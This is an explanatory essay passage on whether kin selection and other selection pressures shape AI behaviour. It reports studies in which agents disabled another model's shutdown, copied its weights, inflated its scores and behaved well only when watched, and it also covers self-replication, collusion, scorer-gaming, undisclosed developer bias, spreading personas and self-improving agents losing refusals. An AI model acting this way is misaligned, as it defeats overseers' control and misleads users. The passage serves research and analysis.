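For a copy, *q* is 1, so *r* stays at 1 as the trait spreads. But once A has completely replaced B, *p* is also 1, the formula gives 0/0, and selection has no variation to act on. The copies may keep helping one another, but if an update removed that tendency from all of them at once, selection would not restore it.

Help must also go to carriers of the trait more often than it would by chance. If A's copies help whichever system is nearest, and 90% of nearby systems carry the trait, but so do 90% of all competitors, then *r* is zero. A modified copy of A that accepted help but gave none would also be a problem, because it would leave 12 successors while each helper left 11, and so would spread among them.

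### Helping among simulated robots

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. The experiment included both clones and unrelated robots. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or divide it equally among the other seven and keep none. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network that controlled its wheels and whether it shared.

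The researchers set relatedness by varying how many robots in a group of eight were clones of one another. Eight identical robots had a relatedness of 1. Seven clones and one unrelated robot had a relatedness of about 0.75, because two robots picked at random from the group were both clones with probability 7/8 × 6/7. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations for each combination, or 500 in total. Each population had 1,600 robots and evolved for 500 generations. Robots that earned more rewards were more likely to pass on their genes.

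The robots began with random genes and at first shared about half the items they delivered. Sharing became nearly universal where relatedness exceeded *c*/*b* and almost disappeared where it was lower. Where the two were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour, and the amount of sharing came to differ between populations by chance. Unrelated robots stopped sharing even when *c* was only 1% of *b*.

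*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares robots paired with clones and robots paired with random partners. Those paired with clones evolved to help often, while the others ended up helping less than chance alone would produce. The robots could not recognise their clones or remember past encounters. Selection could therefore favour help among copies of an AI system that did not know they were copies, as long as they mostly dealt with one another.

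Waibel and colleagues designed their experiment so that the effects of helping on fitness added up, so their result does not settle van Veelen's question about cases where those effects interact. Their robots also helped within groups of eight but competed with all 1,600 robots for places in the next generation. If each group had instead filled its own eight places, a group of generous clones would have had exactly as many successors as a group of selfish clones.

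This is the problem of local competition. Suppose a fraction *a* of the places that help creates come at the expense of the helper's own group. A group of clones then gains only

(1 − *a*)(*b* − *c*)

from each act of help, which is nothing when all competition is local. Partial relatives do worse. In a large group of full siblings, with a cost of one and a benefit of three, the advantage disappears when half the competition is local. Beyond that point, selection favours withholding help.

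Copies of an AI model could compete with each other or with rival models. If a firm reserves 100 servers for one model, the model still has 100 servers when one copy gives up its server to another. But if copies win customers from a rival model by helping each other, their total number can grow.

### What copies inherit

Biologists usually trace relatedness through genes. In AI systems, a tendency to help could come from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its instructions, its stored memory or its persona (the character it presents to users). Which systems count as kin depends on the source of the tendency.

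If an AI system's disposition to help others comes from its weights, every copy of the model is kin. If it comes from an instruction such as "help other agents on this project", two different models with that instruction are kin, and two copies of the same model with different instructions may not be. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) notes Anthropic's finding that groups of its Claude agents colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted, despite having identical weights.

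Shared memory can also link systems that otherwise differ. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* notes that relatedness is usually, but not always, genetic, and that robots can help others with whom they share information even when this lowers their own chance of survival. A persona is even easier to transfer. A developer can train a new model on an old one's conversations, and the new model may acquire the old one's habits without any of its weights.

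Copies of a model may stop being kin after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The formula gives a separate answer for each trait. Suppose half of a model's fine-tuned versions keep its tendency to help, and 20% of all competitors have the same tendency. Relatedness is then (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375, so selection favours helping only if the recipient gains more than about 2.7 times what the helper loses. If only 20% of the fine-tuned versions keep the tendency, relatedness is zero. At 10% it is negative, and selection opposes any help to them that leaves the helper worse off. Relatedness can fall this far even if fine-tuning leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, because only the changes that affect helping matter.

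### Superorganisms of copies

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers how kin selection might affect emulations, the software versions of human brains that Bostrom calls uploads. Shulman expects emulations to be able to replace human labour in almost every part of the economy. On his account, copies would diverge after they were made and then deal with one another as relatives. He argues that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

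According to a summary by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala on the forum LessWrong, most of the advantages come from how easily people could duplicate emulations and preserve the ones with useful traits. For example, an employer might start 1,000 copies of a rested and fully trained emulation every morning. If all of them accept deletion in the evening, the employer never pays to run more than 1,000 at once. If they all insist on continuing, the employer is paying to run 30,000 after a month. Employers would therefore have a strong reason to keep copying emulations that did not mind deletion.

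Animal bodies show that groups of near-identical copies can cooperate, since a body's cells are nearly identical and many die for the good of the whole. A superorganism of emulations would face a problem like cancer, because copies that ran for years would accumulate different memories and perhaps different loyalties. Regularly restarting them from a saved original would limit this, much as each new body starts from one cell.

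Shulman thought superorganisms would be more capable and better coordinated, so they might override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, describing Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

Shulman applied the idea to intelligent programs in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The word "sacrifice" can mislead when applied to today's language models. A running copy usually leaves no successors of its own, because developers make new copies from stored weights, so like a skin cell it can disappear at the end of its task without any loss to its lineage. Selection would favour helping other copies only if that help led people, or the systems themselves, to run more copies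 of the same weights.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

Kin selection can explain favouritism among AI systems only if the systems favour others that carry the same heritable tendency and that tendency helped their predecessors leave more successors. Favouritism can also arise in training, because models learn from similar text and acquire similar habits.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models favour machine-written text. For each of a set of products, research papers and films, they collected one description by a person and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between a human and a machine description. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues worry that AI systems that make economic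 decisions could discriminate against people in general.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own text. He allowed for how attractive each model's text was to all the models, and for how strongly each model favoured machine-written text in general. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three categories, the advantage for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An advantage of five points would probably have shown up in the data, but one of two points could easily have gone undetected. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and that the result bears on its business.

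These results suggest that the models favoured GPT-4's writing for its style. Apart from GPT-4 itself, only GPT-3.5 came from the same developer, yet the three models from other developers favoured the writing too. Similar training is a more likely explanation than selection for helping relatives. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model may therefore favour its own writing just because the text is familiar.

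The wider research on self-preference is mixed. Żatuchin's survey reports that Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer. Another group found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Strong models also often prefer their own answers because those answers are right, so some self-preference is justified.

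The evidence for favouritism within model families is better. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own answers, and still found that models favoured others from the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. But models in a family often share training data and a way of writing, so this does not show whether they favour kinship or style. *Value Leakage* (Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias towards a model's developer. When a user mentioned a possible investment and asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Claude models gave a lower probability of it bursting if the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than if it was in OpenAI, and did not disclose the bias.

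Even if these biases began in training, they could later affect selection. If AI systems choose which models companies use, a model that favours its own family will lead to more copies of that family. A preference that all models share would not give one family an advantage over another, but it could give them all an advantage over people.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

Potter and colleagues studied a more serious kind of favouritism in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if the agents followed instructions. Nobody told the agents to protect the other model or rewarded them for doing so. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protection and that the agents learned about the other model from documents in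 the test environment.

All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other model. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), which describes tests of seven of them, reports that agents raised the other model's evaluation scores, changed files to disable its shutdown, behaved well only while someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. With a trusted partner, Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of trials and copied the weights in up to 97%. These are Gemini 3 Pro's highest rates and do not show what an average model would do.

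The models protected cooperative partners more often, but also protected some that they identified as uncooperative. Favouring cooperative partners fits reciprocity better than kinship, while protecting uncooperative ones fits neither very well. Potter and colleagues define the behaviour by its outcome and do not claim that the models have social feelings. Fortune (2026) reports that they considered several explanations, including patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity".

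Selection probably does not explain these results. Developers had little reason to keep models that disobeyed them in this way, and a model that saved another in a test did not gain more successors by doing so. But if an agent outside a test copied the weights of a model with the same tendency, that copy could rescue others. The tendency could then spread by kin selection, even though it came from training on human stories.

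### Labels and similarity

To find out whether models favour relatives, researchers have to change only the partner in a given situation. Cassel and colleagues did this with five models in seven settings. They measured whether a model acted as though another model's welfare mattered, for example by comforting an agent after abusive comments or by giving up its place in a queue for computing time.

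Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini treated partners from their own families better on average, but xAI's Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged across settings, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, although one of these results did not replicate.

The researchers then gave partners false labels. In a resource-sharing task, Claude shared 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT. The label clearly affected how often Claude shared, while the partner's actual model had no detectable effect. Claude usually said it shared to maximise efficiency, and seldom mentioned its partner's identity.

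The label works rather like the mark in Hamilton's greenbeard idea, but such a mark lets a gene for helping spread only if those with the mark also carry the gene. Any agent can call itself Claude, so if generosity towards agents with that name became valuable, agents that lack the tendency to help would have good reason to use it. Cassel and colleagues do not know what causes the bias. They suggest that a model may identify with its family's name, or may trust relatives because it expects them to reason as it does.

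Players that expect each other to reason similarly can cooperate even if they aren't kin. The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma paid 11 each for mutual help and 5 each for mutual refusal. If only one player helped, the helper got 0 and the refuser got 20. If a player expects its partner to make the same choice with probability *s* and the opposite choice otherwise, helping earns 11*s* on average and refusing earns 5*s* + 20(1 − *s*), so helping is better when *s* exceeds about 77%. If it instead expects its partner to match its choice with probability *s* and otherwise always refuse, the threshold is about 45%. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about someone else's, but a purely self-interested player that accepts this reasoning will help a sufficiently similar partner.

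Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) by telling nine models how similar they were to their partner. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the partner's good or the total benefit.

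Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason in the same way, not on whether the two were the same model. These results suggest that similarity causes cooperation and that shared lineage is at most a clue to similarity. However, even poor evidence of similarity affected Gemini and Claude, which responded to high scores when the researchers said the scores came from random coin tosses or dice rolls.

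### Cooperation within a swarm

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a less controlled example of AI agents helping one another. Cassel and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found that agents joined the attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own scores to test techniques that would benefit others. Cassel and colleagues say the agents might have regarded the whole swarm as themselves, in which case they may not have been acting out of concern for others. Other commentators suggest that the agents were following a kind of advance commitment to cooperate, or that training in groups had rewarded such behaviour.

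The last explanation depends on how training assigns rewards. Suppose one copy gives up a point so that another copy gains three. If training rewards each copy's actions according to that copy's own score, such gifts become less common, even though both copies have the same weights. If training rewards all the copies according to their total score, such gifts become more common, because each one adds two points to the total. To test this explanation, investigators would need to know which kind of reward OpenAI used to train the agents.

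## What today's training and markets select for

Training rewards affect how AI agents treat one another, but training is only one of the processes that select among variants. Companies also choose which models to release, hobbyists modify models they have downloaded, some agents rewrite their own code, and users pass on prompts that give a chatbot a particular character. Each process has its own selector, so a trait that spreads in one may disappear in another. The table applies Lewontin's conditions to each process.

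| Level | What is copied | What varies | Who or what decides | Do Lewontin's conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | A network's parameters, from one step to the next | The answers the model tries | A score that developers design | Not for networks, since there is only one; loosely for answers |
| Choice of a model for release | Weights, data and training methods | Candidate versions | Company staff, guided by tests, costs and users | Yes, but with few variants |
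| Derivatives of open-weight models | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions | Anyone who downloads them | Yes |
| Self-modifying agents | The agent's code | Changes the agent makes to its code | Tests and a rule that researchers set | Yes |
| Prompts and personas | Text | Wording, which users and models change | Users and the platforms they post on | Probably, though differences in spread are unmeasured |

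Training, release and most self-modifying agents fit the breeder scenario of Müller and colleagues, because people set the criteria and can stop the copying. Open-weight models and personas are closer to the paper's ecosystem scenario, because nobody controls all the copies.

### Training and release

Gradient descent adjusts a single network, so no network can outbreed another, but a kind of answer can spread. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. Suppose the odds of a flattering answer start at 1 to 1,000 and each training step raises them by 1%. After 1,000 steps the odds are about 21 to 1, and the model flatters 95% of the time. The flattering answer has spread much as a fitter variant spreads through a population, although the network gains nothing from it.

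The score determines which answers spread. Developers often train a second model to predict what people will like and use its predictions as the reward. Lo and Zhao cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising harder against such a reward model can widen the gap between predicted and actual quality. Self-protection could spread in the same way if it raised the score. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop will finish more tasks than one that obeys, so a score that counts only finished tasks makes this disobedience more common. Adding a large enough penalty for disobedience makes it rarer.

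Choosing a model for release is selection among whole systems. A company might train eight candidates, release one, and reuse its data and methods for the next model. A company that releases four models a year goes through only 40 generations in a decade, fewer than the 97 that a variant with a 10% advantage needed to take over in the earlier calculation. But each choice can end seven of the eight lines at once, so a trait that the company measures can change a great deal in a few releases. A trait that it doesn't measure may change by luck or because it accompanies something the company wants.

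OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests what such choices can reward. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post drafted with AI assistance, OpenAI's safety team warned that the new version was too flattering, but users who tested it came back more often and the company released it. The post is weak evidence of decisions inside OpenAI, but the company did withdraw the update within days, after public complaints. If the account is accurate, OpenAI first selected for return visits, as Hendrycks would expect, and then selected against a model that had embarrassed it publicly, as Boudry would expect.

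With open-weight models, thousands of people make these choices independently. They fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it to run on a cheaper computer, and others build on the result. Some publish versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, so a trait the original developer selected can disappear in one step. It is less clear how self-protection would spread here. A file of weights cannot resist deletion while nobody is running it, and people have little reason to share a model that disobeys them. Users probably select for obedience to themselves, which protects other people only if the user means well.

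### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest example of evolution among AI agents is in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code around it, which provides its tools and working methods. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The new agent then takes a coding test. The system adds it to the archive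 if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its test score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 40% and has four children is about as likely to reproduce again as one that scores 20% and has two. No agent's chance ever falls to zero. Nature doesn't penalise having many offspring in this way. The rule stops one successful line from crowding out the rest, and it gives low-scoring agents time to produce better descendants. The best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored worse than their parents.

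The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The improvements included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. Progress soon levelled off when the first agent did all the redesigning. One bad change also held back everything after it when the system kept only the latest version. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved code solved 59.5%.

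Here the agents varied, children inherited their parents' code, and better code led to more children. Skill at coding tests spread. The designers required each agent to be able to edit code, and this was the only requirement that resembled a drive to reproduce. The agents could not change the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Once in the archive, an agent stayed there without having to do anything, so protecting itself would have brought no advantage. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but this design gave selfish agents few ways to gain an advantage. They warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify any misalignment.

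Later systems change which agents get to have descendants, or give agents more control over how they change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The search can therefore favour an agent with a mediocre score if its descendants are good. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If agents could also edit the tests, they could raise their scores without doing the work any better.

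### Safety losses in self-improving agents

Agents can also lose safeguards while improving at ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps it follows).

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and wrote itself notes on the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

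In one experiment, a program revised an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to help it solve more coding problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each problem and combined them into a final answer. However, the final step favoured detailed answers, which could do more damage when the request was harmful.

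Nobody had rewarded harm in either experiment. The programming problems gave the agents no reason to refuse, so a good score didn't show whether an agent would refuse a harmful request. Similarly, chickens that breeders selected for fast growth often have weak legs, which nobody wanted. Biologists call it a correlated response when selection on one trait changes another.

The loss can be gradual or sudden. Models that trained themselves on problems they had invented became less safe step by step, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Shao and colleagues also gave leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a memory of questionable shortcuts that had gone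 well. The models took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases, but never without the memory. In one case, a medical agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound.

The results on tools are weaker evidence of evolution, because Shao and colleagues did not measure whether the agents became less safe as they changed. Agents made or used their own tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and even the best model rejected only 7.28% of outside software with hidden malicious code, but the agents may have been careless from the start.

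Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

These findings support Hendrycks's claim that pressure for performance can weaken safeguards, but they do not show that the agents became selfish. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests has become more obedient, which is almost the opposite of resisting control. The experiments mostly followed a single agent as it changed, so they did not test whether unsafe agents leave more successors than safe ones.

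### GPT-4o's return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users grieved as if they had lost a friend or lover, and their campaign brought the model back within days (Adele Lopez, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, 2025). OpenAI later retired it anyway.

Hendrycks expects this kind of dependence to keep systems running, though in this case it was emotional and the people who depended on the model were customers. GPT-4o's manner made people attached to it, and their attachment kept it in service longer, without the model needing to plan the campaign.

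But staying in service is different from reproducing. The extra months gave GPT-4o more conversations, but its manner would spread only if later models inherited it. That could happen if a company made the next model warmer to avoid another protest, or trained it on the old model's conversations. Lopez suggests another route, in which future models learn from accounts of the campaign that such tactics work. Users delayed GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI's final decision to retire it shows that the company still controlled which models it ran.

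### Personas that spread through users

Lopez also describes AI personas that seemed to recruit people to spread them. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and repeatedly found the same pattern. A user came to believe that a chatbot had "awakened", began to post on its behalf, and eventually let it write most of the posts. She calls these Spiral Personas, after a symbol they often wrote about. Most cases began with GPT-4o. She found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April.

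The users and personas spread two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer records of a particular persona that let a user restore it or move it to another company's model. Some personas also produced manifestos intended to enter the training data of future models.

The seeds come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. They vary because people and chatbots change their wording, and they pass on some of their effect. When Lopez tried a few in ChatGPT 5, about half produced the right kind of persona, although she thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced such personas unprompted. Nobody has measured whether some seeds spread further than others because of their content.

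Many similar personas could have appeared without copying themselves. Lopez estimates that people started about 15.8 billion GPT-4o chats between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If one chat in ten million produced such a persona independently, there would be about 1,600 of them, none descended from another. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find "their" ideas elsewhere. This suggests that the similarities came from GPT-4o itself more than from a chain of copying. Her method also favours personas that make people post, because her search would have missed those that users kept private, however common they were.

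Lopez saw the phenomenon cool after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, which fits a reproduction number below one. Suppose GPT-4o produces 1,000 new personas a month by itself, and every two personas lead to one new one the next month through seeds. The number of new personas settles at 2,000 a month. If GPT-4o stops producing them, the number falls to 1,000, then 500, then 250. The cooling is only suggestive, though, because the model came back within days, perhaps in a weaker form, and users were also losing interest for other reasons, such as catching their chatbot in an obvious lie.

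Lopez thinks the personas most likely act as parasites without malicious intent, because they happened on behaviour that spreads them. She uses the word "parasite" only for cases where the user is harmed. One commenter objected that the comparison ignores what users believe. People who think a sentient being needs help will naturally post on its behalf, and describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers would similarly miss why Christians spread it. Another replied that claims of sentience help a persona spread whether or not they are true.

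These views are compatible. Red flowers spread where the local pollinators prefer red, and knowing what the pollinators can see helps predict which colours will spread. Similarly, users' beliefs could determine which personas spread, and a theory that ignored them would predict very little.

*Persona Parasitology* suggests that, if personas are like parasites, the harm they do may depend on how they spread. A persona that relies on its user to post for months spreads less if the user breaks down or loses internet access, so selection should favour milder ones. One that spreads through a single popular post could do more harm and still succeed. Researchers could also test for selection by running old and new versions of the same seed on one model. If selection has been acting, the later versions should tend to produce personas more reliably, or persuade more people to pass them on.

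### Copying, self-protection and selection

Three findings about AI systems are distinct, though people often confuse them: that the systems can copy themselves, that they protect themselves or their work during a task, and that some leave more successors because of an inherited trait. A system could do either of the first two without any past selection for that behaviour.

The evidence that AI models can copy themselves is partial. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that strong models completed replication from start to finish in simplified, contained tests, while small models managed many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that the strong model was installing a much smaller one, not literally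 copying itself.

Researchers have seen protective behaviour more directly in tests. Potter and colleagues found that some agents stopped the shutdown of other models. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model had conflicting versions of the same programming job and used self-copying malware against one another. The copying served each instance's assigned job and does not show that Claude had a general wish to survive.

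Selection for an inherited trait certainly occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where better code led to more descendants. It probably also occurs when companies reuse the methods behind their successful models. In both cases people decided what succeeded, by choosing the test or the product. None of these tests measured whether self-protective variants left more successors than otherwise similar ones. The personas may be an exception, since seeds exist to produce more personas, but Lopez did not trace which seeds produced the most.

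According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents in the July 2026 incident were trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That suggests they were pursuing a score and not their own survival. The difference between these aims could narrow if developers trained later models on such results, because the scores would then affect which behaviour became more common.

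Finding out whether earlier training favoured this behaviour would take much more access than outsiders usually have. METR says independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data and measuring the effect. If the behaviour disappeared when they removed examples in which fooling a scorer had earned a reward, that would be good evidence that training had selected for it.
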